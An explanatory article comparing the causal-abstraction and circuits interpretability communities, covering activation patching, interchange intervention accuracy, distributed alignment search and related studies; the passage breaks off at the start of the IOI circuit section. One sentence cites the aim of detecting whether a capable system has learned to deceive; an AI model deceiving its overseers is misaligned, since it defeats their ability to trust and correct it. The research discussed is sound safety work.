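# Causal abstraction and circuits research: how two interpretability communities work and what they advise about rigor

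## Who are the two communities, and why do they work differently?

Causal abstraction and circuits research are two approaches to interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network until its outputs are good, and the developers do not know in advance what computation the trained network will perform. Researchers in both communities examine the network's internals and try to describe that computation in terms a person can follow.

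The academic NLP (natural language processing) interpretability community has studied the internals of language models since about 2016, mostly around the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The circuits community grew out of a project that began at OpenAI in 2020 and continued at Anthropic. Many of its members came from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The two communities now study the same models with largely the same tools. They differ more in where they think an investigation should begin.

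### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Most current language models are transformers. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI transformer, is convenient to describe because it is relatively small.

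GPT-2 Small first turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. Each of its twelve layers then adds to those numbers. The running total at a given token position is called the residual stream. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda's December 2022 guide to the circuits community's vocabulary, compares the residual stream to shared memory, because one layer's results can reach later layers only through it. An activation is any intermediate value the network computes, whether a single number or a whole list.

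Each layer of GPT-2 Small has twelve attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) with 3,072 neurons. Each head computes which earlier token positions are relevant to the current one and copies information from them. The MLP then processes the information at each position separately.

Neel Nanda, who had worked on circuits at Anthropic, gave an example on the podcast AXRP in 2023. When a model reads the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", attention heads gather the pieces of the landmark's name at the name's last token. MLP neurons there respond to the full name and add the information "is in Paris" to the residual stream. Later heads copy that information to the prompt's final token, and the model outputs "Paris". Nanda offered the neuron step as a prediction and called the evidence for the overall route "reasonably suggestive".

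### Directions in activation space

Single neurons often make poor units of explanation, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also treat an activation as a point in space (768-dimensional space, for GPT-2 Small's residual stream) and look for meaningful directions. A direction is a list *v* of 768 numbers, scaled to length 1. To measure how far an activation *a* extends along it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

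*a · v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₇₆₈v₇₆₈*

Several directions together span a subspace, as two directions span a plane.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks encode concepts as directions. Part of its appeal comes from a 2013 finding that in one language model's word vectors, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. Nanda also gives an argument from architecture. A transformer mostly does addition and matrix multiplication, so a later layer can extract a concept with little computation if the concept lies along a direction.

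How far the hypothesis holds depends on which properties researchers look for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the model's activations. Probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but under a description the researchers had not tried first.

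Other concepts do not lie along a single direction under any description found so far. Lee and colleagues give the examples of days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and numbers in addition problems, which some arrange in a spiral. They distinguish the strong hypothesis that all features are directions from the weak one that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well. That seems right, and it makes linear methods a reasonable first tool, though failing to find a direction is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

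### Activation patching

Reading a concept off the activations does not show that the network uses it. For that, researchers intervene. Activation patching, the basic intervention in both communities, works like this:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in". At one chosen place, say the output of one MLP layer at the landmark's last token, overwrite the activation with the saved one.
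3. Let the rest of the run continue from the altered value.
4. Check how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for other places in the network.

If the patch moves the answer to "Paris", the patched location carried information about which landmark the prompt named. The usual score is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The softmax's normalising term cancels, so the score equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

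A patch traces only the difference between two inputs, so the choice of prompts matters. Both prompts here are in English and both ask for a location, so the patch cannot locate the parts of the network that handle the language or the request for a location. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model stores the language of the text.

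Researchers can also patch part of an activation. If *a* is the current activation and *b* the saved one, replacing *a* with *a + (b · v − a · v)v* swaps in *b*'s component along the direction *v* and leaves the rest of *a* unchanged. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls this "subspace activation patching" or "distributed interchange intervention".

The two communities use different names for the same things throughout the field. Academic researchers usually call activation patching an "interchange intervention". They call the overwritten run the "base", while circuits researchers tend to call it the "destination". Atticus Geiger and colleagues, who developed much of the theory on the academic side, propose in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) to treat "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but they warn that some authors also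 use "patching" for other interventions, such as setting an activation to zero.

Work that uses patching often studies indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that does not repeat. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how GPT-2 Small does this and described a circuit, a subset of the network's components that together produce the behaviour. The task suits patching unusually well because it has two candidate answers to compare, any pair of names fits the template, and changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the answer. Critics have called it a toy problem chosen because it is easy to interpret, and Nanda, who admires the work, grants that the criticism is fairly legitimate.

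### Two histories

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace how two communities came to study the same subject. NLP researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016, before transformers existed. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which soon became one of the most popular workshops at ACL conferences, and in 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference.

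Academic researchers used probing as one of their main tools, and they learned some caution from it. Without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more linguistic information from random vectors than from trained ones. The researchers adopted stricter baselines and used causal interventions to check the probes' findings. That experience gives them reason to want a precise claim stated before an experiment starts.

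The circuits community began in computer vision. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill, in March 2020. Their opening essay, *Zoom In*, describes the work as only a first step toward understanding a single vision model and invites readers to join through an open Slack channel. At that time, interpretability in vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The circuits approach was new to computer vision, and Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish it from saliency maps.

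After several of the researchers had moved to Anthropic, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended circuits research to transformer language models. Academic NLP researchers had already been working on interpretability in language for five years, but the two groups barely met. Until mid-2023, circuits researchers shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Machine learning researchers in general also paid little attention to NLP. At ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited work from the main computer vision conference as cited work from any ACL conference.

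In 2023, after circuits researchers had begun to publish at academic conferences, other researchers complained that they were overlooking earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that one paper ignored about five years of work on its own topic. Jacob Andreas joked that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Others said particular results were not new. The history of activation patching supports these complaints. Nanda credited the method to a 2022 paper on factual recall, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one by Geiger and colleagues.

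This history comes from the academic NLP side. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to that community and published their paper at BlackboxNLP. They document the quarrel largely with social media posts by NLP researchers, though they did discuss the paper with Olah and Nanda. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) tells a similar story and adds the circuits side's reply that its detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into model behaviour. However, its account is not independent, because it draws on Saphra and Wiegreffe. It also calls AI safety the common goal of both communities, which fits the circuits side much better than the academic one.

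Nanda wrote in 2022 that mechanistic work more often studies concrete models on concrete tasks in great detail and tries to understand them fully. Beyond that, he offered no sharp boundary. He said the field "mostly feels distinct to me" in its culture, its research taste and the kinds of evidence that people care about, and he told readers that he was biased. His guide, the best known from the circuits side, and the main history from the academic side both describe the groups as separated more by culture than by technique.

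### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

One result of this history is a word that nobody can use safely without a definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use:

- **Narrow technical:** research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms, at the level of its internal activations.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals.
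- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the circuits community.
- **Broad cultural:** all interpretability research, especially on language models.

If researchers who regularly publish at ACL train a probe to read verb tense from a model's activations without performing any intervention, their paper is mechanistic in both broad senses and in neither narrow one. Some academic researchers want an even stricter technical meaning, which would require an explanation to cover the whole causal path from input to output. That would exclude most of the early work called mechanistic.

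The narrow cultural meaning describes people. Saphra and Wiegreffe apply it by sorting papers according to whether the lead authors entered the field through the circuits or alignment community or have close ties to the ACL community. "Circuits community" is a plainer name for the first group.

### Where to begin

At its simplest, the difference in method is the order of two steps. Circuits researchers typically find the part of the network responsible for a behaviour and then interpret it (*where-then-what*), whereas researchers who use causal abstraction choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network (*what-then-where*).

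On the IOI task, a where-then-what researcher would patch the attention heads one by one, note which of them shift the answer between "Mary" and "John", and study those heads to learn what each contributes. A what-then-where researcher would first write down a procedure, perhaps "find the name that repeats, then output the other name". The next step would be to search for a place in the network that holds the repeated name, and to test whether changing the activation there changes the output as the procedure predicts. (Causal abstraction is the formal account of when such a match holds.)

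The two histories partly explain these preferences, although the link is an inference. Academic NLP researchers have long borrowed from linguistics and automata theory, which supply ready-made candidate algorithms. Olah's group had no comparable theory of what the neurons in an image classifier ought to compute. The safety motive also discourages starting from a proposed algorithm, because someone looking for behaviour that nobody intended can hardly write the algorithm down beforehand. On AXRP, Nanda said he wanted to be able to tell whether a capable system was aligned or had learned to deceive, and described much current work as finding out the basic rules of how networks operate.

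Many researchers belong to both groups, publish in both kinds of venue and switch between the two orders of work, sometimes within one paper. The groups also share methods. As Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note, probing is much older than the circuits community, and researchers now often class it as a mechanistic method.

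## What does causal abstraction claim, and how is the claim tested?

A network that adds three numbers correctly might, for example, add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. We can't tell which from its answers alone, but we can by changing an intermediate result, because the two procedures have different intermediate results. Causal abstraction therefore says that a network carries out an algorithm if changes to the algorithm's intermediate results and changes to the corresponding activations have matching effects.

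### Causal models and interventions

The definition treats both algorithms and networks as deterministic causal models. Such a model consists of a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values, overriding their mechanisms. The other variables still follow their own mechanisms.

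One algorithm for the addition task takes the inputs *x*, *y* and *z*, computes an intermediate variable *S = x + y*, and outputs *S + z*. On the input (1, 2, 3), *S* is 3 and the output is 6. If someone sets *S* to 9, the output becomes 12, and *x* and *y* no longer affect it.

In a network, each activation is a variable and the weights determine the mechanisms. Researchers can measure and set all of these variables exactly. *Causal Abstraction* points out that nobody can do this with weather, brains or economies. In one sense, researchers already know every causal fact about the network. They want to find out whether a much smaller model summarises those facts faithfully.

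### The commuting condition

The theory predates its use on neural networks. In 2017 Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition under which two causal models describe the same system at different levels of detail. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), the philosopher Sander Beckers and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern found the condition too permissive and tightened it.

The condition needs two translations. One, written τ (tau), turns a state of the detailed, low-level model into a state of the simpler, high-level model. The other, written ω (omega), turns a low-level intervention into a high-level one. The high-level model *H* abstracts the low-level model *L* if, for every allowed intervention *i*,

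*τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))*

Here *L(i)* stands for the values of all the low-level variables after the intervention *i*. Intervening in the low-level model and then translating the result (the left side) must give the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the high-level model (the right side). When the results match, mathematicians say that the two routes commute. Giving a network an input counts as an intervention on its input variables, so the condition also covers ordinary behaviour.

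In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 people vote on a proposition after a campaign has aired one, both or neither of its two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each voter. The high-level model replaces these with the vote totals of three groups, each made up of 33 people who respond to advertising in the same way, and a variable for which side won. Changing which advertisements run gives the same high-level result whether the change is made directly in the high-level model or made in the low-level model and then translated into high-level variables. Forcing one particular voter to vote yes has no clear high-level counterpart, so the example allows interventions only on the advertisements.

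Beckers and Halpern showed that if few enough interventions are allowed, two unrelated models can each satisfy the 2017 condition as an abstraction of the other. They expected a stricter version, constructive abstraction, to be most useful in practice. It divides the low-level variables into separate clusters, one for each high-level variable and sometimes a leftover cluster that the high-level model ignores.

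Researchers who study neural networks mostly use constructive abstraction, although definitions still differ in detail. For example, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that only some definitions of the broader relation require every high-level state to have a low-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern wanted that requirement because without it the supposedly simpler high-level model can contain details that the low-level model lacks.

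### Adding three numbers

For a trained network, researchers start with only part of the translation τ. They know which digits the input vectors stand for and how to read the output, but they are still trying to discover what the activations in the middle of the network stand for.

Interchange interventions (activation patches), which Geiger and two co-authors used in 2020, avoid this problem because a researcher never has to invent an activation and guess its meaning. The patched-in activation comes from a real source input, and the hypothesis says it should stand for the value that the high-level variable takes on the same input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) connected these interventions to Beckers and Halpern's theory.

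Suppose the hypothesis is that one location in the adding network stores *x + y*. Take the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 9). In the high-level model, *S* is 4 + 5 = 9 on the source input, and setting *S* to 9 on the base input gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher copies the activation at the chosen location from the network's source run into its base run and checks whether the output is 12.

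If the location actually stores *y + z*, the patched network will output 1 + 5 + 9 = 15, and the hypothesis fails on this pair. Some pairs cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. With the source (4, 5, 6), the *x + y* hypothesis predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 and the *y + z* hypothesis predicts 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, so a network that stores either sum would pass. The predictions coincide whenever *x* and *z* change by the same amount from base to source, and here both rise by 3. Geiger and colleagues use this pair to illustrate the method in 2021, but they also require the equality to hold for all pairs, which removes the ambiguity.

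To establish the whole algorithm, a researcher would also have to find a location that stores *z* and test it in the same way. A probe might read *z* from the location that is supposed to hold *x + y*. But if the output always matches the prediction when that location is patched from sources with many different values of *z*, the network is not using the information about *z* there.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

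The commuting condition either holds or fails, and for networks trained on realistic tasks it almost never holds perfectly. Researchers therefore count successes. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which goes back to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. For *n* inputs, each paired with every input as a source,

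*IIA = (1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[N(i ← j) = H(i ← j)]*

*N(i ← j)* is the network's output on base input *i* after patching from source input *j*. *H(i ← j)* is the high-level model's output after the matching intervention. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. In practice, the comparison covers only the final outputs, not the other variables.

The adding network is simple enough to work out by hand. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs. Suppose the location stores *y + z* and the researcher tests the *x + y* hypothesis. The predictions agree when *x* and *z* change by the same amount, which happens for 67,000 of the million pairs, so the IIA is 0.067. Other possible contents of the location give these results:

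| What the location holds | Output for base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 9) | IIA of the *x + y* hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| *x + y* | 12 | 1.00 |
| *y + z* | 15 | 0.067 |
| *x* alone | 9 | 0.10 |
| *x + y + z* | 18 | 0.10 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 0.067 |

Wrong hypotheses score close to zero here because the output can take 28 values, so two procedures seldom agree by accident. On a task with two possible answers, a false hypothesis may agree with the network half the time or more. An IIA of 0.7 could therefore be strong evidence on one task and very weak evidence on another, so researchers have to compare it with a baseline for the same task.

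IIA is also an average, and a high average can hide rare inputs on which the explanation fails. *Causal Abstraction* notes that Beckers and two colleagues proposed a measure in 2019 that instead takes the largest error over all interventions. It also argues that some safety uses may need a perfectly faithful explanation on certain inputs but tolerate errors elsewhere. For those uses, the worst-case error seems a better measure than the average.

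### Variables spread over many neurons

Early applications of the method patched whole neurons or groups of neurons. This works only if the network stores each variable in its own set of neurons, which networks often do not do.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

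*h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂*

*h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂*

The network answers "true" if *h₁ + h₂* is greater than 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right.

Let the base be (0, 1) and the source be (1, 1), with the hypothesis that the first neuron stores the first input. If so, patching that neuron should change the first input from 0 to 1 and the answer from "false" to "true". The activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Swapping in the first neuron's source activation gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54. The answer stays "false", so the hypothesis fails.

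Yet the network does represent the two inputs separately. It encodes the first input along the direction *v* = (0.94, 0.34), which involves both neurons. A researcher can patch only that direction, using the subspace patch from the previous section. The source activation minus the base activation equals *v*, so the patch adds *v* to the base activation. The result is (0.60, 1.28), which sums to about 1.88, and the answer becomes "true". The hypothesis about the algorithm was right, and only the assumed location of the variable was wrong.

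### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced with this example, finds it by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks. Each training step works like this:

1. Pick a base input, a source input and a high-level variable.
2. Make the swap in the high-level model and record its output as the target.
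3. Make the swap in the network, along the current candidate direction.
4. Measure how far the network's output is from the target, using cross-entropy (a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities), and adjust the direction to reduce the error.

The target usually isn't the correct answer to either input. In the addition example, the target is 12, and the correct sums are 6 and 18. The training therefore rewards directions that let the researcher control the hypothesised variable separately from everything else.

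DAS learns a rotation of the whole activation space and assigns each variable a block of the rotated dimensions, so a variable can occupy several dimensions. Several variables can then receive values from several sources at once. Training changes only the rotation, not the network or the high-level model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* had used the same kind of objective to train the network itself to have a desired structure.

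A search that tunes directions until the swaps succeed can overfit, so researchers have to measure IIA on pairs of inputs not used in the search. Geiger and colleagues also tested how well DAS can do where there is nothing to find, by running it on randomly initialised networks that performed at chance. In small networks, DAS could not raise IIA at all. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, IIA rose because the search could exploit the large amount of random structure. Other researchers later argued that DAS can produce illusory findings in trained networks too.

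### Comparing two pairs of objects

The main demonstration of DAS used a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So AABB and ABCD are true, and ABCC is false. Geiger and colleagues trained a small three-layer network until it solved the task perfectly, including for objects it had never seen.

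They then compared three algorithms that all solve the task. The first computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. The second computes only the left result as an intermediate step. The third carries the identity of the first object forward and does all the computation at the end.

In the network's first layer, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm with both intermediate results. The algorithm that computes only the left result reached 0.99, as expected, because it is a less detailed version of the same procedure. The first-object algorithm never got above 0.55, close to the chance level of 0.50. Without DAS, the researchers would probably have rejected a correct hypothesis, because a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60 for the algorithm with both results, and the whole-neuron alignment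 closest to the one DAS had found reached 0.73.

These scores may not come from held-out data. The experimenters generated 640,000 examples to train each alignment and 19,200 to test it, but the caption of their results table describes the scores as accuracies on training data. With so many examples and such a small network, training and test accuracy are unlikely to differ much.

The "left pair matches" variable could have recorded whether the two objects match, or it could have stored their identities side by side for a later comparison. To find out which, the researchers searched within the aligned subspace for the identity of the first object. IIA stayed at about 0.50, so the network had stored whether the objects match there, but not their identities.

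The same check gave a different result on a language task. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "A man is talking to someone in a taxi". DAS found a perfect alignment for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second. But a further search inside the aligned subspace recovered the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the subspace mostly stored the two words rather than the relation between them. Even a perfect score can therefore leave open what a variable contains, and finding out takes a further hypothesis and another search.

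### The Alpaca study

These networks were small, and the researchers had trained each one for a single task. Later in 2023, in *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a general instruction-following model with seven billion parameters. They knew of no earlier attempt to scale causal abstraction to a large general-purpose language model, though Alpaca is tiny and weak by current standards.

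The prompt told Alpaca to answer yes if an item cost between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. It then gave the item's price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers kept the two amounts 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because the model made too many errors with smaller or larger gaps.

They also had to change DAS, because in the original method the researcher chooses the size of the subspace beforehand, and trying every size would mean thousands of runs for Alpaca's 4,096-dimensional activations. Boundless DAS learns the size along with the rotation. It starts with soft boundaries between the blocks of dimensions and gradually sharpens them. In successful runs, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the dimensions.

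The researchers wrote down four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly, and searched for each one at several layers and token positions:

| Algorithm | Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
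| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds, stored together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the price against each bound. Both boundary algorithms have an IIA at or above the model's own accuracy of 0.85. That accuracy is normally close to the ceiling for IIA, since a model that makes mistakes will also make them after a patch, but a patch can occasionally put the model into a better state and raise the score. The left-boundary algorithm is again a less detailed version of the two-boundary one, so the two are compatible.

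The scores of the rejected algorithms are harder to interpret. Bracket identity scores 0.72, roughly halfway between the baseline for a worthless algorithm (about 0.60) and the ceiling for a perfect one (about 0.85). That is far below the boundary algorithms, and the score doesn't show what bracket identity gets right.

The study's best evidence comes from tests in new settings. The researchers fixed the alignment they had learned in one setting and reused it in another:

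- An alignment learned with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars reached an IIA of 0.95 with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51.
- With irrelevant text in front of the instruction, IIA was 0.83.
- When the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", IIA was again 0.83.

In each case IIA came within about a percentage point of the model's accuracy in that setting, which suggests, according to the paper, that the explanation also applied outside the conditions of the search. All of these tests concern prices and bounds, so they show robustness to changes in wording and numbers rather than to new kinds of problem.

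A control with an untrained model shows why these robustness tests are necessary. Wu and colleagues ran it after reviewers asked whether IIA was well calibrated. Boundless DAS tunes a rotation matrix with 16.8 million entries, and on a randomly initialised model of the same design it found alignments with an IIA of up to 0.69. Always guessing the most frequent answer would have scored 0.66. The researchers also found directions that made the untrained model output "dog" and "give" in place of "yes" and "no". However, the untrained model's IIA fell to zero in all the robustness tests. The researchers expect very large models to be more prone to such accidental alignments.

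### The workflow, and what a failure means

Geiger and colleagues described the procedure in 2021 as three stages: state a hypothesis as a causal model, search for an alignment, and verify it with interchange interventions. Later studies filled in the details, and a careful investigation now runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a task that the network performs reliably, so that there is a definite behaviour to explain.
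2. Write down several algorithms that would solve the task, and find input pairs on which their predictions differ.
3. Search for each algorithm's variables at a range of layers and token positions, usually with DAS.
4. Measure IIA on new pairs, and compare it with the network's accuracy, a random rotation and the rival algorithms.
5. Keep the best alignment fixed and test it in changed settings.
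6. Look inside the aligned subspaces for simpler variables that could account for the result.

A perfect IIA over all the relevant interventions establishes that the algorithm is a correct description, though perhaps not the only one. A low IIA is less conclusive because it can have several causes. The network may use another algorithm, or the search may have looked in the wrong layer. The network may also encode the variable non-linearly, in which case a rotation cannot isolate it. Gradient descent may also have settled on a poor rotation, which is why both DAS studies ran each search three times and reported the best result. Wu and colleagues say that failing to find a structure with their method does not prove its absence, and that the hypotheses researchers think to test limit what they can find.

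Because of this asymmetry, a failing score does not help a researcher choose between trying more locations, a larger subspace or a new algorithm. Intermediate scores, which are more common than outright failures, leave the same uncertainty. In a 2021 case study, Geiger and colleagues tested two networks on a hard set of logical inferences. They found that the one based on BERT, which was 88% accurate, partly realised their proposed algorithm. The other showed no such structure, but it got only 46% of the answers right, so there was little successful behaviour to explain. A single overall IIA does not show whether the BERT-based network followed the algorithm loosely on every input, or exactly on some inputs and not at all on others.

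### Dividing the inputs

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the inputs into those that the hypothesis explains and those that it does not, instead of using a single score. They write that current practice can show that a hypothesis is imperfect but gives no guidance on how to improve it. Geiger is one of the senior authors, so this criticism comes from within the causal abstraction school.

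Their method has four steps:

1. Specify the task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that the network's errors do not count against the hypothesis.
2. Find a candidate alignment with DAS or ordinary patching.
3. Test every pair of inputs in both directions and link the two inputs if both patches give the predicted output. Then search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs have links.
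4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and examine what separates the groups.

Li and colleagues explain the steps with a small model trained to compute *(A and B) or C* from three true-or-false conditions. DAS found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. When they divided the inputs, the well-explained group consisted mostly of inputs on which *A and B* was false, so the final answer was the same as *C*. The location actually held *C*, so it appeared to hold the final answer on inputs where the two match.

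The arithmetic supports this reading. If each condition is true half the time, independently of the others, a location that holds only *C* would score about 0.81 when tested as a record of the final answer. So in a yes-or-no task, a location can score near 0.8 even if it contains only one part of the variable being tested. Li and colleagues used the split to add *A and B* to the hypothesis as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and arrived at the full algorithm.

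Another test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google language model that had not been trained on the task. The prompt listed ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who had filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the relevant statement's position in the list and then looks up the name at that position. If so, patching from a prompt that asks about the seventh statement should make the model give the name in the seventh statement of the base prompt.

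Li and colleagues sampled 512 prompts that the model answered correctly and tested all the pairs. Only 24% worked in both directions. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last one, but failed for the six in between. A classifier used only this rule to select inputs. Among the inputs it selected, IIA was 90%, and 81% of the pairs worked in both directions. A second classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Among the inputs it selected, IIA was 98%, and 97% of the pairs worked in both directions.

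A hypothesis will score high on inputs selected because it succeeds on them, so the result depends on whether the classifiers can recognise such inputs among new ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found the same pattern by hand in 2025, so the experiment is a good check on the method but not a discovery about the model.

High agreement within a group can also be trivial. In a third experiment, on whether Llama-3.1-8B stores the language spoken in a city separately from the city's other attributes, overall IIA was only 14.3%. The method found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so a patch with no effect would pass the test. Li and colleagues rightly treat this result as a diagnosis of failure, because the alignment separated a few major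 languages but did not capture language in general.

The paper acknowledges two limits. First, most of its hypotheses had a single variable, and errors may accumulate when several variables interact. Second, the method still needs a task and a candidate hypothesis to start from. In the logic example, the starting hypothesis could be as crude as "this location holds the answer", but the researchers had built that task and already knew which conditions to look for.

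## How does a circuits researcher begin without a hypothesis?

A circuits researcher working in the where-then-what order first observes when a part of the network is active and what it affects, then proposes what it does. The researcher then tests the proposal with interventions, as in causal abstraction.

### Close observation

In *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues defended this order of work by comparing it to early microscopy. Robert Hooke published drawings of cells in the 1660s, but Theodor Schwann did not state his cell theory until 1839. Olah's group thought interpretability was at a similarly early stage, because researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. The group had spent thousands of hours examining individual neurons, and took its examples from the image classifier InceptionV1.

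The circuits researchers did start with some assumptions, which they called speculative: that directions in activation space (often single neurons) correspond to meaningful features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the last claim. These assumptions describe the kinds of parts a network has but leave open how it performs any particular task.

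The essay's main example is a family of neurons that seem to detect curves, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that they do. For instance, when they optimised an image to activate one neuron as strongly as possible, the image contained curves. When they rotated an image that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation gradually faded and the neuron for the next angle became active. They also found a curve-detecting procedure in the weights, and when they set all the weights by hand to carry it out, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They acknowledge that these arguments do not rule out something else occasionally activating the neurons, but it would be hard to explain all seven results if the neurons did not detect curves.

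The researchers did not expect an image classifier to contain "high-low frequency detectors", neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. These neurons probably help to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Anyone might have guessed that the classifier detects curves, but nobody would have hypothesized these detectors, which makes them the essay's best argument for looking first.

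Olah and colleagues wanted claims about circuits to be falsifiable. They thought someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. They accepted that such claims cover far less than a whole model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites several recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible.

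### Reverse engineering small transformers

Elhage and colleagues compared the work to reverse engineering a computer program. A programmer who has only the compiled file can read every instruction but must work out what they are for. Interpretability researchers can likewise read every weight in a network but must work out what the weights do. Elhage and colleagues began with the simplest transformers they could build, which had at most two layers and no MLPs, hoping to find patterns that would recur in larger models.

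A transformer with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention heads lets the model also use a single earlier token to adjust its prediction. In two-layer models, the researchers found induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally", a head in the first layer records, at the position of "Sally", that the preceding token was "Aunt". When "Aunt" appears again, an induction head at that position finds the record and copies "Sally" into the prediction.

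This analysis treats where a head attends separately from what it copies. To determine where to attend, the head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each position it can attend to. The content it copies is called the value.

Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLPs, and they called this a major weakness of their work.

### Tracing the IOI circuit

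The best-known investigation of this kind in a real language model is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research's study of the IOI task. The researchers chose the task partly because a simple rule solves it, so they knew from the start what GPT-2 Small had to compute, but not how its components computed it.

The first step was to measure the behaviour. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

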